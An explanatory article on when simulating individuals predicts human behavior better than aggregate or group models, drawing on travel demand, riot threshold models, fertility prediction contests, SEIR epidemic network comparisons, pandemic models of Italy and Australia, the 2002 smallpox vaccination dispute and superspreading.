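# When Predicting Human Behavior Requires Modeling Individuals

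## Models of populations and models of people

Models that predict human behavior differ in how finely they divide a population. An *aggregate model* has variables that describe the whole population, such as the number of people infected or a country's total consumption. A *group model* splits the population into classes, by age, place or industry, and treats the members of each class as alike. An *agent-based model* simulates each person or firm separately, with rules for how they act and interact. Epidemiologists, economists and transport planners use all three, and some researchers now prompt language models to answer surveys as a given person would.

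A model of the individuals in a population sometimes predicts better than a model of the population as a whole. The gain depends on what one wants to predict and on *heterogeneity*, the differences between individuals that affect the outcome. Models of individuals are also harder to build and can go wrong in more ways.

### One city at three levels of detail

Take a city of 200,000 people, each of whom either makes a trip on a given day or stays at home. Bierlaire, in *Aggregation and forecasting*, a set of lecture slides on transport demand, supposes that the chance of travelling rises with income y along an S-shaped curve:

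P(travel) = e^(−3+3y) / (1 + e^(−3+3y))

An aggregate model of this city represents its people only by their mean income, which is 1.25 in the units of the example. At that income the curve gives a 67.9% chance of travelling, or about 135,800 travellers. A group model with six income classes applies the curve to each class and adds up the results.

| Income | People | Chance of travelling | Expected travellers |
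|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 4.7% | 949 |
| 0.5 | 30,000 | 18.2% | 5,473 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 50.0% | 25,000 |
| 1.5 | 50,000 | 81.8% | 40,879 |
| 2 | 30,000 | 95.3% | 28,577 |
| 2.5 | 20,000 | 98.9% | 19,780 |
| All | 200,000 | 60.3% | 120,657 |

An agent-based model would give each of the 200,000 people an income, draw a random number to decide whether that person travels, and count the trips. If people don't influence one another's choices, the total will match the one from the six classes, apart from random noise, because everyone in a class has the same chance of traveling. The simulation becomes useful when its rules include things that income classes leave out, such as two colleagues sharing a car or a commuter staying home today after sitting in traffic yesterday.

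Many models fall between these levels. Rahmandad and Sterman (2007), in *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, treat aggregate and agent-based models as regions in one space of assumptions. A modeler can add chance events to an aggregate model without representing individuals, or can track each person's state while ignoring who knows whom. Ignoring these connections usually means making a *mean-field approximation*, which replaces each person's actual contacts with the population average. The standard epidemic equations do this by assuming that an infectious person meets susceptible people in proportion to their share of the whole population. In the city example, this approximation would make every driver respond to the city's average traffic instead of the traffic on their own road.

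### The average, the spread and the person

A forecaster might want the population average from this model, which is that 60.3% of people travel, or the spread of outcomes, meaning how far the total could differ from its expected value. If people decide independently, the daily total has a standard deviation of about 160 trips, so nearly every day falls within 500 trips of the expected 120,657, which is close enough for a transport company to plan on.

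The model predicts individual choices less accurately than the city's total, because errors about individuals largely cancel in the total. For the 50,000 people with an income of 1, its predictions are no better than a coin toss. A forecaster who knew the exact curve and everybody's income, and guessed the likelier choice for each person, would still guess wrong for about 21% of people.

Simulating people and predicting what individuals will do are separate tasks, and a model can do either without the other. A study of Dutch births shows both cases. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell et al., 2026) reports a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The contest scored predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted parents who had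 a child with the share of actual parents the model identified. A perfect score is 1. The best model built on survey answers reached 0.76, and the best built on population registers reached 0.59, though births were rarer in the register sample, which lowers F1. Both winners were ensembles of decision trees, which made a prediction for each person without simulating anyone.

Sivak and colleagues then simulated individuals to estimate the best F1 anyone could reach on the survey, not to predict whether a particular person would have a baby. Each simulated person had an age, a partner or none, and a fixed intention to have a child or not. Chance determined the month of conception, whether the pregnancy survived, and whether contraception failed. With full knowledge of the three traits, the estimate was 0.86 to 0.94, depending on how many births are assumed to result from failed contraception.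 Biological chance therefore explains part of the shortfall from a perfect score. The rest reflects missing data, imperfect methods, or chance events in work and relationships, which the simulation left out.

### When averaging loses nothing

Replacing people with their average gives the exact average response when each person's response is a straight line and all the lines have the same slope. Suppose every household makes two trips a week plus one more for each unit of income. Households with incomes of 1 and 10 make 3 and 12 trips, an average of 7.5. A single household with their average income, 5.5, also makes 7.5. The result stays exact if households have different starting points, because those average separately from income.

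If the households instead have different slopes, so that one adds a trip for each unit of income and the other adds three, a raise of one unit produces one extra trip or three depending on who gets it, even though mean income rises by the same amount. The economist W. M. Gorman worked out the corresponding condition for consumer demand in 1953. Total demand depends only on prices and total income if and only if each household's spending on a good is a straight-line function of its income, with the same slope for all households. *Gorman revisited* (Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues, 2013) tested this condition on a panel of Spanish households and strongly rejected it.

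When a response is curved, applying the curve to the average person can give the wrong average response, even if everyone follows the same curve. Under Bierlaire's travel curve, a household with income 1 has a 50% probability of travelling and one with income 10 is practically certain to travel, so the average probability is 75%. At their average income, however, the curve gives 100%. For the whole city, using average income gives 135,800 travellers instead of 120,657, an overestimate of 13%.

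How much this matters depends on the question. If everyone's income rises by 0.5, the six-class model predicts 156,777 travellers, an increase of 30%. The average-income model predicts about 180,900, which is 15% too many, but its predicted increase is 33%. A planner who needed only the growth rate could accept that difference. Using six classes removes the error here because all members of a class have the same income. Curvature is therefore a good reason to move from an aggregate model to a group model, but a much weaker reason to simulate 200,000 people.

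### Granovetter's crowd

Averages are even less reliable for prediction when people influence one another. The classic demonstration is a sociology paper, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), which considers choices whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others have made them, such as joining a strike or walking out of a boring lecture. A person's *threshold* is the number or share of others who must act before that person does.

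In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person joins a riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the first person riots alone because nobody is willing to be second.

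An aggregate model that gave everyone the average threshold would predict no riot in either crowd. Averaging within ordinary groups hardly helps. If the model sorted the original crowd by threshold into ten classes of ten and gave each class its own average, the most riot-prone class would have a threshold of 4.5, so the model would still predict no riot.

What the prediction needs is the whole distribution of thresholds, which is still less than a simulation of each person. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

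r(t+1) = F[r(t)]

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. This is one equation for the entire crowd. It keeps the differences between people and makes a mean-field approximation about their contacts, since everyone reacts to the same overall share of rioters.

The jump also occurs with a less artificial set of thresholds. Granovetter took thresholds from a bell curve with a mean of 25 and varied only the standard deviation. As the standard deviation rose toward 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Just past 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100.

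Whether someone joins a riot can depend as much on their friends as on their threshold. A person with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100 stays out. But if that person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them already rioting, and friends count double, the perceived share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. Attempts to derive the range of outcomes algebraically failed once the model included friendships, so Granovetter used computer simulation. Under most of the friendship patterns he tried, the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 most often produced one rioter instead of 100. The altered crowd stayed near one rioter under every pattern. Simulating individuals and their ties therefore gave results that could not be derived from the equation.

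The example also shows how much outcomes can vary among crowds from the same population. Suppose that thresholds in a large city are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and that crowds of 100 form at random. By chance, 37% of the crowds contain nobody with threshold 0. Another 14% or so contain one such person and nobody with threshold 1. About half of all crowds therefore end with no rioters or one, while riots in the others can grow much larger. A forecast for the next crowd should therefore give a range of possible outcomes and their probabilities.

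All of this assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let simulated people join too early or hold back too long, with an average error rate of 3%, and let rioters go home again. With a mean threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, exact thresholds had produced nearly complete riots in a quarter of the crowds, while the others fizzled. With the errors, crowds of 100 converged on full participation within about 25 steps, because someone always joined early by mistake and filled the gap in the thresholds. Crowds of ten remained hard to predict. A little unpredictability in each person can therefore make a large crowd more predictable, which is another reason to distinguish between predicting people and predicting crowds. Granovetter's paper contains no test against real crowds, and these newer results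 also come from simulations. They show what interaction can do, but how often real crowds are this close to a tipping point is an open question.

### What detail costs

A more detailed model has more quantities to estimate, and the data may not be available. Bierlaire calls it hopeless to know the relevant facts about every individual and instead uses a sample of 500 people, in which low incomes happen to be overrepresented. Applying the correct travel curve to each person in the sample and multiplying the total by 400 to match the size of the city gives 67,542 trips. That is 44% too low, compared with an error of 13% from using average income. Weighting each person by the true size of their income class corrects the estimate but requires data about groups.

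Individual rules are also hard to recover from totals. *Calibration* means choosing a model's parameters so that its output fits observed data, and very different rules can fit equally well. Suppose that one person in a crowd of 100 riots. The other 99 might all have thresholds of 2, or they might be people who would never riot. The number of rioters is the same in both cases. But if a second instigator replaced one of the 99, everyone in the first crowd would riot, while only the two instigators would riot in the second. A model with the wrong rule would therefore fit the original data perfectly but mispredict the effect of this change.

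*BeforeIT.jl* (2025), which presents software for simulating whole economies, notes that models of individuals often need more computing power and more extensive calibration than conventional ones. Rahmandad and Sterman worry more that slow models leave less time for checking how results change with the assumptions, and that complicated ones are harder to understand. The work of representing every person in a population may also lead modelers to take birth rates as given, when an aggregate model built with the same effort could let births respond to food supply and health care.

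Modeling individuals may add nothing where people are much alike. *Validation and Inference of Agent Based Models* (2021) compares this to water in a container, where tracking the water level is more useful than tracking the individual parts. But a group model may sometimes need more parameters than a model of individuals. A group model with ten age bands and 20 districts has 200 classes and, in principle, 40,000 rates of contact between them. A few rules about households and workplaces might generate all of those contacts. *Planning as Inference in Epidemiological Models* (2020) similarly argues that agent-based models may be easier to estimate, because their parameters often describe actual choices and behavior.

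### Testing whether detail helps

For prediction, added detail is worth having if the detailed model beats the best simpler one, the *baseline*, on new data. A model with many adjustable parts can fit chance patterns in the data used to build it, so the fair comparison is an *out-of-sample forecast*, a prediction tested on data that played no part in building or fitting the model. The measure of accuracy must also suit the target, because a good forecast of the city's total trips is not evidence that the model can predict who will travel.

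Weather forecasters call the margin over a simple reference forecast *skill*; their reference might be that tomorrow will be like today. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, applied the idea to particular people. From more than 15,000 variables recorded between a child's birth and age nine, they predicted 484 outcomes at age 15, such as school suspensions and household income. They trained up to 15,160 models per outcome, and they chose the winner on one part of the data and scored it on another, since the best of thousands of models will look good partly by luck. Their measure was

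R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model) / (squared errors of always predicting the average)

with the average taken from the training data. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than giving everyone the same answer. The median was 0.03. The baseline was a regression on a single variable, and the median gain over it was 0.01. For 31% of outcomes the baseline did better than the selected model. The result fits an earlier contest, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), in which 160 teams predicted six outcomes and only slightly outdid a simple benchmark.

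The choice of baseline can change how much a model appears to improve prediction. In the Dutch contest, the winning survey model scored 0.76, while a regression on basic demographic facts scored 0.25. But a regression on people's stated intentions to have children scored 0.64, and only 38% of the submitted models beat it. The teenagers' height was one of the few outcomes for which Cantrell and colleagues found a large gain over the baseline, from an R² of 0.33 to 0.62. That baseline used only the child's sex. When they added height at age nine, the two-variable regression also reached 0.62.

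## The same epidemic simulated with equations and person by person

Epidemics are a good test of what individual detail adds, because the standard epidemic equations can be derived from a simulation of individuals by adding a few simplifying assumptions. A researcher can run both models with the same disease and the same first cases, so any difference in the results comes from those assumptions. The two models produce much the same epidemic if people mix freely, but the equations tend to predict too large an outbreak if people mostly meet the same few others. In that case, a policy can appear worth its cost in one model but not in the other.

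### From contacts to equations

The *SEIR model* sorts people into four compartments: susceptible (S), exposed (E), infectious (I) and removed (R). Exposed people have caught the disease but have no symptoms yet, and removed people have recovered or died. In Rahmandad and Sterman's version, exposed people can already infect others.

For a susceptible person k, the risk of infection per day is a sum over everyone who carries the disease:

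risk to k = Σ c_j × w_jk × p_j

Here c_j is carrier j's number of contacts per day, w_jk is the chance that each contact is with k, and p_j is the chance that the contact transmits the disease. An agent-based model applies these risks person by person and uses random draws to determine who falls ill.

The equations need three assumptions. Everyone at the same stage of the disease has the same contact rate and is equally infectious. Everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, so that w_jk is 1/N in a population of N people, which is the mean-field approximation. And the number of new infections always equals its expected value. Adding up the risks of all S susceptible people then gives the number of new infections per day:

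f = (c_E p_E E + c_I p_I I) × S/N

If exposed people develop symptoms at a rate ε per day and ill people recover or die at a rate δ, the whole model is

dS/dt = −f

dE/dt = f − εE

dI/dt = εE − δI

dR/dt = δI

Under these constant rates, someone who has been ill for a month is no more likely to recover tomorrow than someone who fell ill today. That is wrong for most diseases, but modelers can correct it within the equations by splitting each stage of the disease into several. Rahmandad and Sterman gave their simulated individuals the same unrealistic recovery times, so this assumption can't explain any difference between their two models.

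The *basic reproduction number*, R0, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. In Rahmandad and Sterman's hypothetical disease, an exposed person has four contacts a day for an average of 15 days, each with a 5% chance of transmission, which makes three infections. The person is then ill for another 15 days on average, with 1.25 contacts a day and a 6% chance of transmission, which adds 1.125. R0 is therefore 4.125, similar to estimates for smallpox. In the equations, R0 also determines F, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease:

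R0 = −ln(1 − F) / F

An R0 of 4.125 gives an F of about 98%.

When their assumptions hold, the equations are nearly as accurate as simulating each person. *Heterogeneously structured compartmental models of epidemiological systems* (2025) derived equations for several kinds of epidemic from rules for individuals, including equations for the average value of a trait within each compartment, and the results agreed closely with simulations of the individuals. The accuracy of the equations for a real epidemic depends mainly on how far people's contacts depart from the assumptions.

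### Two hundred people on five networks

Rahmandad and Sterman simulated 200 people, two of them exposed at the start, and varied who could meet whom. In a fully connected network, anyone can meet anyone, as in the equations. In the other networks, each person has ten links on average. A random network assigns these links at random. In a scale-free network, a few hubs have many links and most people have few. A ring lattice arranges everyone in a circle and links each person to the five nearest neighbors on each side. A small-world network starts from the same ring but redirects 5% of the links to people chosen at random.

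Each network had a uniform version, in which everyone had the same expected number of contacts, and a varied version, in which some people were up to seven times as sociable as others and people with more links had more contacts. The average contact rate always matched the one in the equations. Rahmandad and Sterman ran each of the ten combinations 1,000 times and recorded the day the number of ill people peaked, the share of the population ill that day, and the share that ever caught the disease.

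| Model | Contacts | Peak day | Ill at peak | Ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | uniform | 48 | 27.1% | 98% |
| Fully connected | uniform | 50 | 29.1% | 97% |
| Fully connected | varied | 45 | 27.1% | 90% |
| Random | uniform | 53 | 26.5% | 92% |
| Random | varied | 50 | 25.1% | 86% |
| Scale-free | uniform | 61 | 24.6% | 92% |
| Scale-free | varied | 44 | 23.9% | 80% |
| Small-world | uniform | 87 | 18.1% | 92% |
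| Small-world | varied | 84 | 16.5% | 83% |
| Ring lattice | uniform | 84 | 9.3% | 65% |
| Ring lattice | varied | 75 | 8.5% | 51% |

Clustered contacts slow an epidemic because an infectious person's neighbors have often caught the disease from one another already. Differences in how many contacts people have speed it up at first, because sociable people catch the disease early and pass it on. But those people recover or die early, and the less sociable people who remain spread it less, so fewer people catch it in the end.

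Rahmandad and Sterman argue that many of these gaps matter little in practice. Suppose officials knew that their population had the scale-free network with varied contacts, and knew every parameter exactly. On average, the epidemic would peak on day 44 with 23.9% of people ill, while the equations predict a peak on day 48 with 27.1% ill. But because nobody can know who will happen to meet whom, officials who wanted to be 95% confident of having enough hospital beds would have to prepare for a peak anywhere from day 4 to day 75, with 4% to 31.5% of people ill. In all ten combinations, the equations' peak day fell within the range that covered 95% of runs. Their share of people ill at the peak fell within that range in six combinations, and their share ever infected in only three.

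This is a lenient test. On the uniform ring, the simulation runs varied so widely that the equations pass with 98% ever infected, although the simulations averaged 65%. Chance also has a larger effect in a population of only 200. When Rahmandad and Sterman simulated 50 people, the equations' peak share fell within the 95% range in every combination. With 800 people, it fell outside even the 99% range on the small-world and ring networks, so in a city of millions chance would probably hide less of the error. But Rahmandad and Sterman used the simplest version of the equations and networks that never change, and both choices make the gaps larger. Epidemiologists usually divide the population further, for instance by age and place.

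The gaps also depend on how contagious the disease is. With R0 cut to about 2, the equations predicted that 81% of people would catch it, while an average of 25% caught it in the uniform small-world network. With R0 doubled to 8.25, both figures were close to 100%.

In 1.8% to 6.8% of the runs, depending on the combination, the outbreak died out before reaching 10% of people. The equations can't produce this, because they always give an epidemic when R0 is above 1. A *stochastic compartment model*, which moves whole numbers of people between compartments at random, can produce it without simulating individuals.

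Newer work has found the same weakness in equations that leave out chance. In *Coevolution of epidemic dynamics and network topology driven by disease fatality* (2026), where deaths alter the contact network, equations reproduced the general behavior of an agent-based model, but infections that died out in the simulation persisted in the equations as a small infected fraction. This is usually harmless for large populations, according to *Mobility-Informed Coupling of ABM, PDE, and ODE Models for Pandemic Simulation* (2026), which compares models for Germany. It matters for policies that aim at zero cases, which are hard to represent because a compartment almost never reaches zero and the equations don't track individual infections.

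### Fitting an outbreak and predicting a policy

For a new disease, epidemiologists usually calibrate a model to the reported cases. This takes little computing time with equations, but much more with an agent-based model, which simulates each person. *ABM-UDE* (2026), which develops faster substitutes for agent-based models, reports that one calibration of CityCOVID, an agent-based model of 2.7 million people in the Chicago area, took more than 32,000 runs and about 420,000 processor-core hours.

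Rahmandad and Sterman tested whether refitted equations could replace the simulation of individuals. They took 200 simulated outbreaks from each of the ten combinations and fitted the equations to each outbreak as if it were real, adjusting the incubation time and the two transmission probabilities to match the cumulative number of cases. The median R² was at least 0.985 in every combination. This R² is the squared correlation between the fitted and simulated curves. A high score is easier to get on this measure than on the baseline comparison that Cantrell and colleagues used, because two S-shaped curves that rise at about the same time correlate strongly even if one ends up higher.

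The equations fit well, but with the wrong parameter values. For the scale-free network with varied contacts, the median estimate of R0 was 2.27 instead of 4.125, and the median estimate of the incubation time was 3.6 days instead of 15. The formula for F explains much of the error in R0. If uneven contacts stop an outbreak after 85% of people have caught the disease, the equations can match that total only with an R0 of about 2.2. Chance also adds error. On the uniform, fully connected network, the median estimate of R0 was nearly right, at 4.21, but estimates from single outbreaks had a standard deviation of 1.71.

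These errors matter when a policy changes people's contacts. In another set of simulations, contacts began to fall after the second confirmed case and reached 15% of their normal level by the tenth. On the scale-free network with varied contacts, an average of 24.7% of people still caught the disease. The original equations, with the true parameters, predicted 19.0%, and the refitted equations predicted 6.1%. Refitting had reproduced the limiting effect of uneven contacts by making the disease less contagious, so it was easy to stop in the equations. In the simulation, the most sociable people had spread the disease before the controls took effect.

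Across the ten combinations, refitting improved the prediction of how many people would catch the disease under the policy in six, of the peak day in one, and of the peak share in none. As in the riot example, a close fit to the past did not guarantee a good prediction of a change's effects. Rahmandad and Sterman leave open whether dividing the equations into more compartments would have helped.

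### When quarantine is worth its cost

Individual differences can even reverse a policy decision. Suppose that quarantine costs an amount C per member of the population and that each avoided case is worth b. Ignoring uncertainty, quarantine is worthwhile if

ΔF > C/b

where ΔF is the share of the population that it saves from infection. For the scale-free network, Rahmandad and Sterman estimated a ΔF of 0.75 with uniform contacts and 0.59 with varied contacts. If C is two thirds of b, officials should therefore impose quarantine on the uniform population and not on the varied one. The basic equations give a ΔF of 0.79 and would recommend quarantine for both.

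Varied contacts reduce the benefit of quarantine partly because fewer people would have caught the disease without it. More people also catch the disease despite quarantine, because the disease reaches the most sociable people before the controls begin. Average ΔF ranged from 0.41 to 0.80 across all ten combinations and the equations, so the choice of model changes the decision only when quarantine costs between 0.41b and 0.80b. Chance matters about as much as the choice of model here, since the standard deviation of ΔF within a combination averaged 0.21.

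The simulated fall in contacts can equally represent people choosing to avoid one another. It had a larger effect than any individual-level detail, reducing the share ever infected in the equations from 98% to 19%. With behavior fixed, varied contacts and the network least favorable to spread together reduced it only to 51%. If frightened people stay at home, compulsory quarantine may add little, and if they flee to other cities, it may be worth more than the model suggests. An aggregate model that includes such reactions can therefore be a better guide than a detailed simulation that leaves them out. However, the size of this effect is an assumption, which Rahmandad and Sterman chose to roughly match an estimate of how far transmission fell during the 2003 SARS epidemic.

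### Italy with 57 million agents or 39 areas

Simulations of whole countries are now common. *A Systematic Review of Spatial Epidemiological Modeling Approaches* found agent-based models in 52 studies of COVID-19, or 47.7% of those it covered. The review notes that agents often move through the same disease stages used in spatial compartment models, which can make the two kinds of model nearly equivalent, and it asks whether the agents are always necessary.

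In *Comparing large-scale computational approaches to epidemic modeling* (2010), Ajelli, Gonçalves and colleagues tested this on an imaginary influenza pandemic that starts in Hanoi and reaches Italy. Their agent-based model used census data to place 56,995,744 people in households, schools and workplaces. In this model, a third of transmission took place at home, a third at school or work, and a third in the wider community. The other model, GLEaM, was a *metapopulation model*, a group model whose groups are places linked by travel. It divided Italy into 39 areas around airports, connected them with flights and commuting, and split each area's population into six age classes.

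Both models included chance and used the same disease stages, with an average latent period of two days and an average infectious period of three. The agent-based model took its imported cases from GLEaM. Ajelli and colleagues ran each model 50 times for each of three values of R0.

The two models agreed well on timing, with GLEaM's epidemic most often peaking two to four days after the agent-based one. They agreed less well on size. With an R0 of 1.5, 36% of the population caught influenza in GLEaM and 26% in the agent-based model. With an R0 of 2.3, 56% and 49% did. A hospital could use either model to plan for the worst week, but the choice would matter to someone ordering medicine, because the ten-point difference at an R0 of 1.5 amounts to 5.7 million Italians.

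The two models' results differed most for people over 60. With an R0 of 1.5, 28% of them caught the disease in GLEaM and 16% in the agent-based model, while the results for children and teenagers were similar. GLEaM treats everyone in the same area and age class as alike, and people over 60 have the households and working lives that differ most from everyone else's. A group model could perhaps narrow this gap by adding classes for household type or employment.

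GLEaM modeled long-distance travel in more detail than the agent-based model did. It had real data on flights, while the agent-based model spread the disease over long distances only through random contacts that became rarer with distance. Ajelli and colleagues suspect that this explains why the epidemic reached southern Italy and the islands later in the agent-based model. They also suggest that the true size of an epidemic would lie between the two predictions, since the predictions converge as R0 rises. But convergence only indicates that contact patterns matter less when a disease reaches nearly everyone, and both models could still err in the same direction.

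### Recovering the lost detail in Australia

GLEaM and the Italian agent-based model differed in their data as well as their level of detail. In *The effects of local homogeneity assumptions in metapopulation models of infectious disease*, Zachreson, Chang and colleagues (2022) avoided that problem by building a metapopulation model from an agent-based one. They grouped about 23 million simulated Australians by home district and kept the flows of commuters between districts. They also matched the R0 of 2.23, the early growth rate and the imported cases, but the epidemic still peaked higher and ended sooner in the metapopulation model than in the agent-based one.

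Zachreson and colleagues traced the difference to two things that grouping had removed. Within a family, the disease soon runs out of people to infect, even when most of the district is still susceptible. To imitate this, they made the transmission rate β in each district fall as S, the susceptible share of its population, fell:

adjusted β = β × S^λ

With λ set to 0.6, the transmission rate drops to 66% of its original value when half the district is still susceptible. This drop adds to the usual slowdown from having fewer people left to infect.

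Grouping had also mixed schoolchildren with adults. Children have many contacts that can transmit influenza but go to school near home, while adults travel farther and have fewer such contacts. The average resident therefore carried the disease between districts too easily. Zachreson and colleagues corrected for this by keeping 90% of travelers in their home districts. Keeping about 65% there would have been enough to account for the hours people spend at home and for people without a school or workplace. They attribute the rest of the correction to the difference between children and adults.

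With both corrections, the metapopulation model closely matched the height of the peak and reproduced a second wave outside the big cities, though its peak came slightly late. Two numbers replaced much of the detail in 23 million agents. But Zachreson and colleagues found those numbers by tuning the model to match the agent-based epidemic, so a modeler without the detailed simulation would need another way to estimate them. They might also change under a policy such as closing schools, because they partly represent what schoolchildren do.

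### The smallpox dispute

In 2002, American health officials were debating how to respond if terrorists released smallpox. Under *mass vaccination*, a city would vaccinate everyone as fast as possible. Under *traced vaccination*, also called targeted or ring vaccination, health workers would find and vaccinate the contacts of each case. Kaplan, Craft and Wein used equations to model an attack that initially infected 1,000 people in a city of 10 million. According to CIDRAP's *Study says mass vaccination far better than targeted response in smallpox attack*, they projected 560 deaths with mass vaccination and about 200 times as many, 110,000, with traced vaccination.

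Halloran, Longini and colleagues (2002), in *Containing Bioterrorist Smallpox*, reached a different conclusion by simulating individuals. They modeled an attack that began with one to five infected people in a community of 2,000, with households, schools and neighborhoods. Traced vaccination led to only about twice as many deaths as mass vaccination when no immunity remained from old vaccinations, and it did better when some remained. They attributed the disagreement with Kaplan's group to the structure of contacts, which the equations ignored.

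To check this explanation, Kaplan and Wein put Halloran and colleagues' inputs into the equations. The results appear in Kaplan's lecture slides *Vaccination Policy in the Large and in the Small(pox!)*, from about 2004, as deaths per 1,000 people when 80% receive vaccination:

| Vaccination starts after | Mass, individuals | Mass, equations | Traced, individuals | Traced, equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
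| 1st case | 0.9 | 0.4 | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| 15th case | 9.4 | 6.4 | 19.6 | 12.0 |
| 25th case | 13.7 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 33.9 |

For a small town, both models predict about twice as many deaths with tracing as with mass vaccination if vaccination starts after the 15th or 25th case. The equations had given a ratio of 200 for a large city, and they assumed that everyone mixes freely in both places.

Kaplan explains the change by the size of the population. Mass vaccination takes about ten days however the epidemic develops, so deaths depend mainly on how many people the attack infects at first. Tracing can proceed only as new cases appear. If it falls behind, the epidemic keeps spreading, and deaths rise with the size of the population. The ratio of deaths under tracing to deaths under mass vaccination is therefore higher in a larger city. The apparent effect of individual detail came largely from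 comparing a city of 10 million with a community of 2,000.

The two models also differed in other assumptions. In *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination*, Porco, Holbrook and colleagues (2004) note that Kaplan's group assumed patients were fully infectious before they had symptoms, which makes tracing harder. Halloran's group left out the limited number of health workers, which makes tracing easier. Modelers could make either assumption with equations or with simulated individuals. The two groups also judged the policies differently. Halloran and colleagues emphasized that targeted vaccination prevented more cases per dose, while Kaplan counted deaths and put the risk from the vaccine at no more than one death per million people. These measures can favor different policies, because tracing can use fewer doses but result in more deaths.

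However, the inputs do not explain everything, since the equations' death rates in the table differ from the simulation's by as much as half. Kaplan also compared the equations with a model of 800 people from Epstein, Cummings and colleagues' *Toward a Containment Strategy for Smallpox Bioterror* (2002), which favored a hybrid policy of vaccination before an attack and other measures afterward. With the same inputs and perfect tracing, 6% of the population died in the simulation and 0.6% in the equations, a gap that Kaplan does not explain.

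Later models also gave different answers. Porco and colleagues simulated individuals and limited staff, starting with ten cases among 10,000 people. Tracing contained most outbreaks if health workers found 95% of household contacts and 80% of those at work or in social groups, but some fast-spreading outbreaks called for mass vaccination. Elderd and colleagues allowed for uncertainty about the parameters and found mass vaccination better whether their assumptions about R0 centered on 1.8, 7 or 15.4.

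Rahmandad and Sterman cite the dispute as a reason to compare models that share every parameter. Some newer software makes such comparisons easier. In a comparison using *MEmilio* (2026), researchers ran an agent-based model for 20 days, then started the equation models from the resulting state with matching transmission rates.

### The missing outbreaks

There was no smallpox outbreak to test the rival models against. The University of Michigan's *Targeted smallpox vaccination is best, but data still lacking* reports that Koopman, who reviewed the models for *Science*, favored targeted vaccination but warned that data were lacking. The network, Italian and Australian comparisons have the same limitation. They measure how far a simpler model departs from a detailed one, whose households, workplaces and travel are partly guesswork. When GLEaM and the agent-based model differ by ten percentage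 points, at least one must be off by five or more, but there is no way to tell which from the comparison. Ajelli and colleagues left out real data because a fair test would have required them to establish how the outbreak began and how reliably doctors reported cases.

*Understanding the mechanisms of infodemics* (2025) used real data on the spread of misinformation. Its agent-based models reproduced the data better than equations adapted from epidemiology, and the two kinds of model agreed only for certain parameter values. This supports modeling individuals, but a model that fits the data better does not necessarily forecast better. Testing forecasts requires evidence from real outbreaks, such as those of SARS and COVID-19, in which a few people infected many others.

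## What individual variation added in SARS and COVID-19

In the 2003 SARS outbreak and in COVID-19, most patients infected nobody and a few infected many others. Such differences strongly affect whether a handful of cases grows into an epidemic, and they can lower the share of people who must become immune before an epidemic shrinks. Modelers could represent both effects with short equations or by dividing people into a few groups. It is harder to say whether simulating every person would have improved COVID-19 forecasts, because the forecasting contests included few agent-based models.

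### Whether one case starts an epidemic

Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, gave each infected person an individual reproduction number, the number of people that person would infect on average. These numbers vary around R0, and chance determines how many people each case actually infects. The *dispersion parameter*, k, describes how unequal these numbers are. Everyone is equally infectious when k is very large, and a few people cause nearly all infections when it is close to zero. They estimated k at 0.16 for SARS.

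Let q be the chance that one case leads to no epidemic. This happens if everyone whom the first case infects also starts a chain of infections that dies out. If the first case infects n people, the chance of that is q^n, and averaging over the possible values of n gives

q = (1 + R0(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

When R0 is above 1, q is the solution below 1. With R0 = 3 and equally infectious people, the equation becomes q = e^(−3(1−q)), and q is about 6%. With k = 0.16, q is about 76%. Substituting 0.76 into the right-hand side gives (1 + 3 × 0.24/0.16)^(−0.16) = 5.5^(−0.16), which is about 0.76.

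The same formula gives the chances for other values of k, all with R0 = 3:

| Variation in infectiousness | A case infects nobody | One case leads to no epidemic | Ten cases lead to no epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 6% | almost 0% |
| k = 1 | 25% | 33% | almost 0% |
| k = 0.27 | 51% | 65% | 1% |
| k = 0.16 | 62% | 76% | 7% |
| k = 0.1 | 71% | 84% | 17% |

The value k = 1 applies to a simple compartment model with chance events, one infectious stage and a constant recovery rate. People in this model differ only in how soon they happen to recover. The values 0.27 and 0.1 are estimates for COVID-19. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* estimated 0.1 early in the pandemic by comparing imported with local cases in each country. Some countries had imported cases but little local spread, which is likely only if most infected people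 infect nobody. With k at 0.1, about 10% of infected people cause 80% of transmission.

Later contact-tracing data gave a less extreme figure. *Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2* pooled 9,591 cases from 259 studies and estimated k at 0.27. Of these cases, 67% infected nobody, 17% infected one person and 3% infected more than five. The average was 0.88 infections per case, so these figures describe the virus under conditions that limited its spread. The table keeps R0 at 3 to show the effect of k alone.

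Individual variation makes epidemics rarer, but those that do occur grow faster. The average number of cases after a given number of rounds of infection doesn't depend on k, so if 76% of outbreaks die out, the remaining 24% must average about four times the overall mean. A health department could mistake this early burst of cases for a more contagious disease.

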